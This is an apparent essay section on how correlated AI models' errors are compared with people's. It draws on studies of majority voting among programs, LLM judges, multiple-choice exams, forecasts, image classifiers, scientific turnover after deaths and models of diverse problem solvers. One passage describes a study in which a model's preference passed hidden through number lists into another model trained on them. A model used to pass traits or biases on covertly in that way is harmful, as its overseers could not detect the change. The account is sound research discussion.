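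The AI systems wrote better programs individually, but a majority vote of three student programs was about three times as reliable as a majority vote of three AI programs. Voting gave the students about 94% of the improvement they would have got if their programs had failed independently, and the AI systems about 66%. This is the clearest support for the belief that people's errors overlap less, among all comparisons of people and AI systems on the same task.

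The AI result, however, depends mainly on one geometric mistake involving circles. A majority vote of three programs fails on the 419 inputs whenever at least two of them are among the 18 flawed programs, which is true of 31% of the possible triples. The AI programs might have looked almost perfect if the specification had never mentioned circles. The result also doesn't show that variety always helps. None of the 11 admitted programs from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, ever failed, so a group of only Codex programs would have beaten most mixed groups. Voting would not have helped a group in which every program had the circle mistake.

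### Why the two z-statistics are not comparable

Both teams summarised their results with a *z-statistic*, the number of standard deviations by which the observed joint failures exceed the number expected under independence. The students' programs had a z of about 100 and the AI programs had a z of 29. This difference does not show that the AI programs' failures were less correlated, because z measures how confidently a researcher can reject independence and depends heavily on which programs are in the group.

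Ron and colleagues analysed each programming language separately and found that z was 81 for Python, 187 for Rust and 253 for Pascal. Each language had 419 joint failures, and only the number expected by chance differed, from 24 in Python to fewer than 3 in Pascal.

A single bad program can lower z without making the others any more independent. The worst AI program failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps between its failures and those of other programs account for about three quarters of the 115 joint failures expected in the whole group. Failures that remain after voting are a better basis for comparison because they are what a user of the software would experience.

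### Repeated runs of one model

The missile experiment had only one program from each combination of tool, model and language, so it cannot show how similar copies' mistakes are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 problems from programming contests to 12 models. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three prompts, and the researchers discarded those that failed any of three basic tests.

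They then calculated how much more often a majority vote would have been completely right if failures had been independent, and how much of that improvement voting actually produced.

| | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Different programming languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same prompt | 41% | 42% |
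| Different prompts | 44% | 44% |

The groups from one model consist of copies, though the copies may have had different prompts or written in different languages. These groups got about three fifths of the benefit that groups of different models did. All 12 models gained more from voting with other models than from voting with copies of themselves.

Changing the prompt made little difference, even though one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A developer who tells each copy to think differently may therefore get programs that look less alike without much better protection against mistakes.

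These percentages probably understate how useful voting is. The calculation treats every test of a problem as equally hard, but some are so hard that most programmers, human or AI, would fail them. The researchers separated ordinary tests from extreme ones, such as the largest input a problem allows, and failures overlapped more on the extreme ones. Human programmers' failures might well overlap more on those tests too. The study had no human group and did not include the largest AI systems available.

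More variety also did not guarantee more correct programs. GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time on the programs that had passed the basic tests, compared with 97% for the most reliable pair of models.

Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. One problem was to work out how values on a grid were connected. For this problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them shared the flawed idea of relying on totals such as the size of the grid. Knight and Leveson saw the reverse, with unrelated faults causing failures on the same inputs. Programs can therefore share a misconception even when the correlation between their failures is low.

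Older experiments with exact copies found larger gains from voting. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google had the model PaLM generate 40 solutions to each problem in a set of school maths questions, and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, so voting removed about 41% of the mistakes. Most of the remaining mistakes were on problems where the most common answer was wrong.

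Copies do better still when their answers can be tested. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had one model try repeatedly to fix real software faults. With one attempt per fault, the model fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per fault, it fixed 56% at least once. As with the reviewers looking for flaws, one success was enough, because the tests showed which attempt had worked.

### Two people and three models judge the same pupils

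Many jobs have no program to run, so people judge cases by reading them. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), two researchers and three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, classified the cause of a pupil's mistake in each of 100 excerpts from online maths lessons. The choices included an arithmetic slip, a misunderstanding of the idea, and not enough information to tell.

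The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The two people agreed on 71 of the 100 cases, for a kappa of 0.59. Pairs of models had kappas between 0.76 and 0.78. The two people then discussed their disagreements and settled on a joint answer for each case. Each model's kappa with these joint answers was between 0.52 and 0.60.

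The models agreed with one another partly because they made the same mistakes. Their most common error was to classify the pupil's problem as a misunderstanding of the idea, whatever its true cause. In one case the recording cut off before the pupil finished answering. The people decided that nobody could tell what had gone wrong, but all three models classified it as a misunderstanding. A majority vote among the models had a kappa of 0.57 with the people's joint answer, no better than the best single model.

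The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because each model's answer was a majority vote over three runs, which removes some noise, whereas each person judged each case once. The two people would probably have agreed more if each had judged every case three times, weeks apart. Kappa also counts agreement on right answers, so it does not measure how correlated the errors are. The answers treated as correct came from the same two people, who may have shared a bias.

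### What thirty-two models are worth

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared a larger panel of models with a larger crowd of people. In two of its three tasks, judges read a pair of sentences and say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, they choose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and 32 different models then each answered 1,000 items per task once.

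With the most common human answer counted as correct, the 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. But people often disagree about these sentences for good reasons, so Li and colleagues also compared how the models' answers divided with how the hundred people's did. If 60 people say a sentence follows and 40 say it doesn't, an ideal panel would divide 60–40 too. On this measure the 32 models did as well as 2.3, 3.4 or 3.8 people picked at random, depending on the task. Adding an unlimited number of similar models would have raised these figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

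This does not show that people's errors are less correlated. The measure uses the crowd's answers as the standard and treats each person as an independent draw from them, so it assumes that 32 people are worth 32. It cannot count a bias that people share as an error. Suppose 70 of the hundred people accept the faulty argument about roses and living things. If all the models reject it, they are right, but on that item the measure rates them together as worth less than half a person.

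Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models from the less accurate half of the pool. In every case, at least one such replacement made the panel's majority vote more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The best models tended to duplicate one another, so a weaker but less similar model could add more. The gains are small, though, and the researchers chose the replacements using the same items they used to measure the improvement.

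### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice exams show whether two test-takers who both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of exam answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349. In the smaller collection, each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the larger collection, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

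Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to make more similar mistakes. But accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed. If this continues, buying the best system from each of several suppliers will provide less and less protection against shared mistakes.

Chance is too low a standard for these figures, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. Nearly everyone who misses the bat-and-ball problem says 10 cents. If 70% of mistakes fall on one wrong option, 20% on another and 10% on the last, two judges who err independently will pick the same one 54% of the time, which is not far below the models' 60%. Errors in the answer key would also raise the figure, since two models that gave the true answer would count as having made the same mistake. This would affect the best models most, because they make the fewest genuine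 errors. To learn whether models are more alike than people, researchers would need the wrong answers that individual people gave to the same questions.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants suited various jobs, and defined an error as the difference from a human rating. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. But both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so any oddity in that rating makes their errors look more alike.

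The researchers then simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. Even when employers chose their models at random, about a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% would have got none. Part of this gap is reasonable, since poorly qualified applicants should do badly everywhere, and human recruiters would also agree about many of them.

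### Forecasts of the same events

The most quoted comparison between people and models is one of the weakest. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

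As with the economists' forecasts, the shared outcomes inflate this correlation, but the human crowd's results allow a rough correction. People forecasting the same events on Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.084, which suggests that no more than about that much was unforeseeable. Each model's errors had a variance of about 0.16, and the covariance between two models' errors was about 0.125. Subtracting 0.084 from both leaves a correlation of about 0.5, or higher if some of the crowd's own error was avoidable. So the models shared a good deal of avoidable error, but some of it may have arisen because they lacked news that people on Metaculus could follow while a question was open.

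The human figure of 0.1 to 0.3 is harder to support. Spiro credits it to a 2014 paper but does not say which data it comes from. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, is apparently an early version of that paper. It analyses 40 sets of laboratory estimates and 40 years of economic forecasts. Compared with the average judge, averaging everyone's answers reduced the typical error by 37% in the laboratory and by 21% among the economists. If errors follow bell curves centred on the truth, a large group would achieve these reductions at error correlations of roughly 0.4 and 0.6.

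The economists' figure is close to what Diebold and colleagues found for inflation forecasts in the same survey, but lower than the 0.8 they found for growth. Neither 0.2 nor 0.8 is a sound benchmark for the models' 0.77, because the correlation depends on how predictable the events were and how much news the forecasters had in common. Economists face common shocks, unlike people estimating temperatures and prices in a laboratory. A fair test would compare the models with individual people on the same 568 questions, but Spiro had only the crowd's combined forecast.

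### Which images people and machines get wrong

Vision research offers a fairer test, because people and AI systems have labelled the same pictures. In 2020 Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced *error consistency*, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each judge was right or wrong. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they will both be right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so their results will match on 68%. Error consistency is the amount by which the actual match rate exceeds this expected rate, divided by the most it could exceed it. If their results match on 84% of pictures, error consistency is 16/32, or 0.5.

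The test used hard pictures, such as silhouettes and outlines of everyday objects. People were consistent with one another well beyond chance, so they found many of the same pictures difficult. Different neural networks were also remarkably consistent with one another, but the consistency between a person and a network was only slightly above chance.

In 2021 Geirhos and a larger team repeated the comparison with 90 people, who made more than 85,000 judgments. By then the best networks matched people's accuracy on most of the distorted pictures, but they still got different pictures wrong than people did. Most networks still made the same mistakes as one another, including networks trained in quite different ways. Training on far more pictures often made a network's mistakes more like a person's. The networks were image classifiers, not language models, so the results are only indirect evidence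 about today's systems.

The table brings together the results for people and AI systems. A dash means that the study has no human figure.

| Task and measure | AI systems compared | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile program: joint failures, observed and expected | Mostly different models | 1,255 and 126 | 429 and 115 |
| Missile program: share of the possible gain from voting in threes | Mostly different models | 94% | 66% |
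| Contest programs: share of the possible gain from voting in threes | Same model | – | 27% |
| Contest programs: share of the possible gain from voting in threes | Different models | – | 44% |
| School maths: mistakes removed by voting | 40 runs of one model | – | 41% |
| Pupils' mistakes: agreement between two judges (kappa) | Different models | 0.59 | 0.76–0.78 |
| Sentence pairs and explanations: human labels that 32 judges are worth | Different models | 32, by assumption | 2.3–3.8 |
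| Exams: same wrong answer when both are wrong | Different models | – | 60% (chance 33%) and 42% (chance 13%) |
| Forecasts: error correlation | Different models | – | 0.77 |
| Hard pictures: error consistency | Different networks | Well above chance | High |

The two shares for contest programs require a program to pass every test, so they can't be compared directly with those for the missile program. The human and AI figures measure the same thing only for the missile program and the pupils' mistakes, and in both cases the AI systems, which were different models, were more alike than the people. If the pattern for contest programs holds elsewhere, copies of one model would be even more alike.

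### Mixed groups of people and models

If people and models get different cases wrong, a mixed group should do better than a group of the same size made up of only one kind. In 2022 Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested this with noisy pictures. They combined the labels and confidence of one person and one neural network, and found that the pair could be more accurate than two people or two networks. The weaker partner could still help if the gap in accuracy was small enough, and the gap could be larger when their judgments were less correlated.

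In 2025 Nikolas Zöller and colleagues found similar evidence for language models in medicine. They combined 40,762 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models or groups of models. The doctors and the models made different kinds of errors, so when one missed the correct diagnosis, the other often listed it.

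The lessons that Cohn and colleagues studied suggest that a person might be most useful for recognizing when there is too little information to answer. The people decided that 21 of the 100 excerpts contained too little information for a diagnosis, but each model classified only 9 or 10 that way. Adding a model from another company would hardly have helped, because they all gave a diagnosis too often.

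People and models sometimes err in the same places. Spiro compared the kinds of events that each tended to overestimate, across five topics such as technology and health. For questions settled before ChatGPT appeared, the human crowd's biases had a correlation of 0.87 with the models'. For later questions the correlation was −0.28. With only five topics and 60 later questions, neither figure is reliable, but the models may well have picked up some of people's biases from human writing.

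Mixed groups also lose much of their advantage if the people see the model's answer before giving their own. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. It tended to do better when the person was the more accurate of the two, and worse when the AI system was. In many of the experiments, the person saw the AI's advice before deciding, so the result depended on knowing when to trust it. Steyvers and Zöller and their colleagues instead collected the human and AI answers separately and combined them with a formula, which kept each side's mistakes from spreading to the other.

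## Whether science corrects itself by replacing its scientists

A group of people can also correct a shared mistake by replacing its members. Scientists retire and die, and their successors have not spent decades defending the old theories. In his *Scientific Autobiography*, the physicist Max Planck wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar ...", not because the opponents are persuaded. This is often paraphrased as "science advances one funeral at a time". If Planck is right, human institutions can correct errors even when all their current members think alike.

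### Converts, newcomers and departures

People have drawn three claims from Planck's remark: established scientists do not change their minds, newcomers bring the correction, and older scientists hold back new ideas while they are active. Each can be true without the others, and each has a weaker form. A weaker form of the first, for example, is that older scientists change their minds a little more slowly than younger ones.

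Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, use a calculation from evolutionary biology that separates these sources of change. Suppose that 20 of the 100 scientists in a field accept a new theory. Over ten years, 20 scientists leave, of whom 2 accepted it, and 20 join, of whom 16 accept it. Among the 80 who stay, the number of supporters rises from 18 to 38. Acceptance in the whole field has gone from 20% to 54%, a rise of 34 percentage points:

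- Converts contribute 20 points, because 20 of the original 100 changed their minds.
- Newcomers contribute 12 points. They are a fifth of the field, and their acceptance rate is 60 points above the old average.
- Departures contribute 2 points. They were also a fifth of the field, but their acceptance rate was only 10 points below the average.

Sobchuk and Beheim applied this method to the topics of 23,162 works of English-language fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. Topics changed more because authors arrived and left than because individual authors switched topics, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. But unlike a scientific theory, a novelist's topic can't be shown to be wrong by an experiment. For science, Sobchuk and Beheim describe the evidence for Planck's view as mixed.

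### Whether established scientists change their minds

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim by studying whether and when British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The small minority who still rejected evolution after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. But age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, and among those who had converted by 1869, it did not predict how quickly they converted.

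Plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large moving plates, fits Planck's claim even less well. In a 1988 study, Peter Messeri used the papers of 96 North American earth scientists to work out when each began to assume that continents move. Most geologists still rejected the idea in the early 1960s. The few who had adopted it by 1963 had been working 19 years longer, on average, than those who had not, and the gap was 23 years for those who adopted it in 1964. The gap narrowed and then reversed only from 1966, when new measurements were convincing the profession. One likely reason, which Sobchuk and Beheim mention, is that older scientists risked less by holding an unpopular view because their jobs were secure.

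The speed of the change also counts against Planck's claim. According to the physicist James Trefil, once the data were in, geologists gave up their belief in a fixed Earth in less than five years. If careers last 35 years and a field stays the same size, about a seventh of its members leave in five years. Even if everyone who left was an opponent and every replacement a supporter, acceptance would rise by only about 14 percentage points. Most of the change must have come from geologists who changed their minds.

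Planck's own experience also fits his principle poorly. Messeri points out that Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent of Planck's early work on heat, was only five years older than Planck. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win physicists over, was fourteen years older.

These studies are biased because they cover only theories that turned out to be right. If one surprising claim in ten is true, a scientist who rejects them all is right nine times out of ten, but a study of successful theories records only the one mistake. In 2011, for example, many physicists doubted a report that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and the result turned out to be an error caused by faulty equipment. The studies also omit any true idea that older scientists permanently suppressed, so they may understate resistance.

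Mathematicians can change their minds almost as soon as a proof shows they were wrong. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis in 1999, helped check the proof that refuted it in 2026. Few sciences have evidence that decisive, and replacing scientists may matter more where the evidence is open to dispute.

### What happened after 452 deaths

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides the best evidence that established scientists hold back newcomers. The study covered 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, identified by their grants, citations, patents, prizes and academy memberships. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still doing research. Their average age was 61, and at least 185 of them died suddenly.

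The researchers then identified the subfields each star had worked in. They took every paper the star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used software to find related articles. The software compares keywords, titles and abstracts but not citations, so a subfield can include people who had never worked with the star or cited the star's papers. This produced 3,076 subfields, most of them narrow. One starts from a 1998 paper by the biologist Ira Herskowitz on how yeast forms spores, and contains 72 related articles.

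For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 subfields around stars who were still alive. Each starts from a paper published in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, with a similar number of authors and citations, by a star of similar age. They measured the effect of a death as the change in the subfields that lost a star minus the change in the comparison subfields, leaving out the star's own papers.

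| Authors of the papers | Change in output after the star's death |
|---|---|
| The star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| Both together | +5.2%, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

The former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so a modest rise in everyone else's output could outweigh the steep fall in theirs. Both effects grew over the following years, and research grants showed much the same pattern.

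The additional papers were unusually influential. The increase in papers by non-collaborators was larger in each higher band of citations, while the number of their little-cited papers fell slightly. The new papers addressed the subfield's central questions, but they mostly cited work from outside it, drew on more recent ideas, and did not build on the star's papers.

Azoulay and colleagues were surprised to find that most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals within it. These scientists were not necessarily new to science, so the subfield changed direction largely because experienced people arrived from elsewhere, not because of a new generation.

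Stars seldom had the formal power to keep outsiders away. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. The researchers think outsiders did not want to challenge a famous scientist, since the growth occurred mainly in subfields that had lost one of the most accomplished stars. The growth also tended to be smaller where the remaining researchers shared a narrow set of ideas, often published together, or had influence over grants and journals. Many of these last differences were too small to rule out chance, and they are correlations, so they do not prove that these conditions slowed the growth.

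Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. For older stars it was small and uncertain, so old age does not seem to have been the obstacle. If outsiders were avoiding eminent scientists, they were avoiding those in mid-career at least as much as older ones.

An increase in new work also doesn't show that errors were corrected. Azoulay and colleagues did not check whether any of the stars' findings were wrong, and they warn that the newcomers' results need not contradict earlier ones. A subfield might simply have moved on to newer questions without correcting its old mistakes. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so they must have published less in the subfields they came from, and errors there may have survived longer as a result. To measure correction, a researcher would have to start with findings known to be false, such as those that failed to replicate in Many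 Labs 2, and record who stopped relying on them first.

In the 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", though they thought it unlikely that stars harm science overall. They were more cautious in the published article, where they added that gatekeeping might help a young field build on shared methods and drew no policy conclusion.

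### Age and new ideas in millions of careers

Newer studies use publication records to follow whole careers. In May 2026 Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published a paper in *Science* on 12.5 million scientists. They found that older scientists were more likely to connect ideas that nobody had connected before, but less likely to write papers that displaced earlier work (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them", but Wu told Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, that they are "just creative differently".

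The papers a scientist cites get older slowly, by about a month on average for each year of her career. An earlier study, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), found that the average age of a scientist's references rose from eight years to twelve over a forty-year career. A scientist in the fortieth year of her career was therefore citing work published, on average, in the twenty-eighth. She had kept up with most of what happened after her training, though according to Pittwire the paper that scientists cite most often typically appeared two years before their own first paper.

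The finding about displaced work depends on a measure called the *disruption index*. It sorts later papers into a that cite the paper but none of its references, b that cite both, and c that cite only the references. The index is

(a − b) / (a + b + c)

A score of 1 means that no one who cites the paper also cites the work it was based on. Cui and his co-authors take a high score as a sign that a paper has replaced older ideas.

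Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the index measures only citing habits. If only three later papers enter the calculation, and two cite the original paper but none of its references while the third cites both, the original scores 0.33, which counts as disruptive. In the study's own data, the countries with the largest share of disruptive papers are Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%). China has only 26.9%, although its scientists have been publishing for about as long on average as those in Iraq and Nigeria. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may cite differently, for example by replacing international references with local ones.

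The index is even worse at measuring the correction of errors. Suppose a paper proves a famous experiment wrong, and the next ten papers to cite the correction also cite the experiment to explain what went wrong. Then a is 0 and b is 10, so the correction gets a negative score. Azoulay and colleagues also used a version of this index, and found that the newcomers' papers were not especially disruptive. For the same reason, this is weak evidence about whether those papers corrected anything.

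Other research on age and originality gives mixed results:

- Baten (2025) found that teams with more first-time authors produced more disruptive work, which relies on the same kind of measure.
- Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reports on a study in which younger scientists were more willing to try out other people's new ideas.
- *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) describes work by Wray in which middle-aged scientists, and not young ones, made a disproportionate share of significant discoveries.

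There is some evidence that older scientists resist new work as well as producing less of it. Cui and colleagues used software to classify 236 million citations and found that scientists became more critical of others' work as their careers went on, and directed their criticism disproportionately at younger people. Topics changed more slowly in fields with more senior scientists. The ageing usually came before the slowdown, but the researchers say they cannot identify the cause. Their software also counted as critical any citation that compared or contrasted two pieces of work, and many such comparisons are routine.

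Even if older scientists do criticise younger ones, their criticism may be useful. Mill and Popper thought that criticism corrects errors, and an experienced scientist may recognise a mistake that a newcomer is about to repeat. To show that this criticism does harm, researchers would need to know how often it was wrong.

Changes in retirement rules are a more direct test of turnover. In 1994 American universities lost the right to make professors retire at 70, while British universities kept it. According to the *Science* paper, the change caused American scientists to cite older work. But Larrègue and Gingras point out that the gap between the two countries was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. If turnover strongly affected how quickly science renews itself, the change might have had a larger effect, though five years may be too short to see it.

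### Replacing every copy at once

A company can replace the model behind a copy collective in a day. In the earlier example, this would be like replacing all hundred scientists at once. No holdouts remain, so every copy immediately loses any old mistake that the new model doesn't make, keeps any that it still makes, and gains any new ones.

Replacing the old copies with new ones does not correct the work the old copies have already done. Their reports and programs stay in use, and the new copies may build on them, much as scientists still rely on a dead colleague's results.

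A new model's higher score does not show how many of the old model's errors it still makes. Suppose the old model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 100 wrong. If the two models' errors are unrelated, about 20 of the new model's 100 errors will be on questions the old one also missed. If the new model fixed some of the old one's errors and made no new ones, all 100 will be. Models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes, and so do the most accurate models, even when they come from different companies, so the real figure is probably well above 20.

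A new AI model can share its predecessor's errors because of its training data. Both models may learn the same false belief from the same human writing, or the new one may learn it from text the old one wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that transfer through a model's own output can be hard to detect. They made one model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained another model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned owls. This generally worked only when both models had started from the same base model. The experiment passed on a preference rather than an error, but a developer who trains a new version on an old one's output could pass on a bias in the same way.

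Replacing a model can also introduce errors that the old one did not make. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested how well two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, could tell whether a number was prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about what guessing would achieve. One cause was that the June version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked to.

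On at least 33% of those questions, the old version was right and the new one wrong. An operator running both versions could have checked the questions where they disagreed, which would have been easy for prime numbers. Scientists get a similar overlap without planning it, because people of different ages work in the same field for decades. A company has to pay to keep an old model running, and the old model can help catch only the mistakes it doesn't share with the new one.

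## Whether differing minds or opposed interests correct errors

Scientists who stay in their field, and AI copies whose weights stay the same, can still correct an old mistake if another person or copy finds it. The one who finds it may think differently, or may have more reason to look. The distinction matters because a developer cannot easily make copies think differently, but can give them opposing jobs with a one-sentence instruction.

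### A theorem about copies

The best-known mathematical case for differing minds comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their solvers look for the best of several possible solutions. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a mathematician's critique, restates what they assume:

- A solver never moves to a worse solution. If it starts again from where it stopped, it stays there.
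- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool will move on from it.
- One solver does better on average than any other.
- Solvers work in relay, each starting where the last one stopped.

For example, suppose Maya and Tom are improving a bridge, and there are four possible designs.

| Starting design | Value | Where Maya stops | Where Tom stops |
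|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | D | A |
| B | 2 | B | C |
| C | 3 | D | C |
| D | 4 | D | D |

Maya's final designs have an average value of 3.5 and Tom's 2.75. But Maya gets stuck at B, and so would ten copies of her. Tom can move from B to C, and Maya can then move from C to D, so together they always find the best design.

The theorem extends this to large groups. Thompson explains the proof with a die that has one of six solvers on each face. Fifty throws choose a mixed group, which has about a 99.9% chance of including all six. Another 10,000 throws produce a much larger pool, and the best fifty solvers in it will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one. The mixed group always finds the best solution, but the copies sometimes get stuck.

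Thompson objects that Hong and Page's theorem has nothing to do with hiring, since an employer can't choose fifty people from six applicants. But a company can run fifty copies of one model, so the theorem is closer to the case of AI than to the firms Page had in mind. Hong and Page assume, rather than prove, that copies don't help one another. Thompson remarks that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall. However, an operator can assign each copy a different wall, and random sampling of a model's output may let a second copy continue from where the first got stuck.

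She also found an error in the theorem. If two solutions are equally good, one solver may swap the first for the second while another swaps it back, and the group never improves. Ruling out ties fixes this. Her more serious objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial, because a group that can always find the answer obviously beats one that can't. An easy theorem can still be useful, but this one doesn't establish whether real groups meet its third assumption, which fails if everyone in the pool gets stuck at the same solution. A mixed group then gets stuck there too.

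Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers look for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 20, moves whenever one of its steps leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. Ten solvers picked at random did better as a group than the ten best individual solvers. Thompson reproduced this result, but found that groups with the highest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness rather than diversity.

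The solvers she lists suggest a different explanation. Her ten best solvers have only 10 different step lengths between them, while her ten random solvers have 19 of the possible 20. A group gets stuck only where none of its steps leads upward, which is true of about one point in 11 for the best solvers and one in 20 for the random ones. Hong and Page's measure doesn't capture this because it compares lists position by position, so it treats 17-10-6 and 10-6-17 as completely different, though both solvers get stuck in the same places. Differences between solvers did help in the simulation, but only when they gave the group a new step length.

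Random values also make ability less useful than usual, because the values of neighbouring solutions don't help predict a solution's quality. On smoother landscapes, where similar solutions have similar values, groups of the best performers tend to do better than mixed groups, although a larger pool of methods can favour mixed groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* describes a replication of Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show when.

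### Identical scientists who want the same prize

People who think alike may still try different methods if they compete. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than building models by guesswork. If each chemist picks the better method, they all use X-rays, and nobody finds the structure if that method fails.

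Now suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Kitcher compares choosing a method to buying a lottery ticket. A chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so a promising but crowded method can be a bad choice.

Suppose 90 chemists can each choose between X-rays and model building. With unlimited workers, X-rays would succeed with probability 60% and model building with probability 30%. As in Kitcher's simplest case, the two methods never both succeed, and each added worker helps less than the last. Here, n workers give a method a fraction 1 − e^(−n/10) of its maximum chance of success, so ten achieve 63% of it and thirty achieve 95%. If all 90 use X-rays, each has a 0.7% chance of the prize. The first to switch to model building would have a 2.9% chance.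 Others follow until 29 have switched, at which point nobody can gain by switching.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 60% |
| 61 (all want the prize) | 29 | 88% |
| 48 (best possible division) | 42 | 89% |

These chemists have the same beliefs and reason in the same way, yet competition gets them nearly all the benefit of the best possible division of chemists among methods. But competition can fail if a method needs many workers before it produces anything. A chemist who switches alone gains nothing, so everyone may keep using their current method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this by moving whole teams at once.

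Kitcher also imagines a philosopher-monarch who assigns every scientist to a method. The operator of a copy collective has this power and could tell 42 copies to build models, but would have to know that model building is worth trying. Kitcher's example also requires that everyone can recognise a correct answer, so it explains how a group avoids putting all its effort into one method, but not how it notices that an accepted answer is wrong.

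The *priority rule* gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the rule divides scientists among research programmes especially well when a second success adds little to the first. Checking a result is often a second success of this kind. The rule may therefore encourage scientists to try different methods but give them little reason to repeat one another's experiments, unless they expect to overturn a famous result.

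### When it helps to share less

Identical reasoners can also keep different opinions if they see different evidence. In Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), simulated researchers choose between two options, such as an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1%. They don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or worse. Each uses whichever drug she thinks is better, sees her own and her neighbours' results, and updates her belief by the same rule. They differ only in their starting beliefs and their luck.

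Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug. If a researcher gives the new drug to 1,000 patients, she expects 501 successes, compared with 500 for the old drug, but luck typically moves the result by about 16. If everyone sees the same unlucky results, they may all go back to the old drug, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer connections, a few researchers never see those results and keep testing the new drug.

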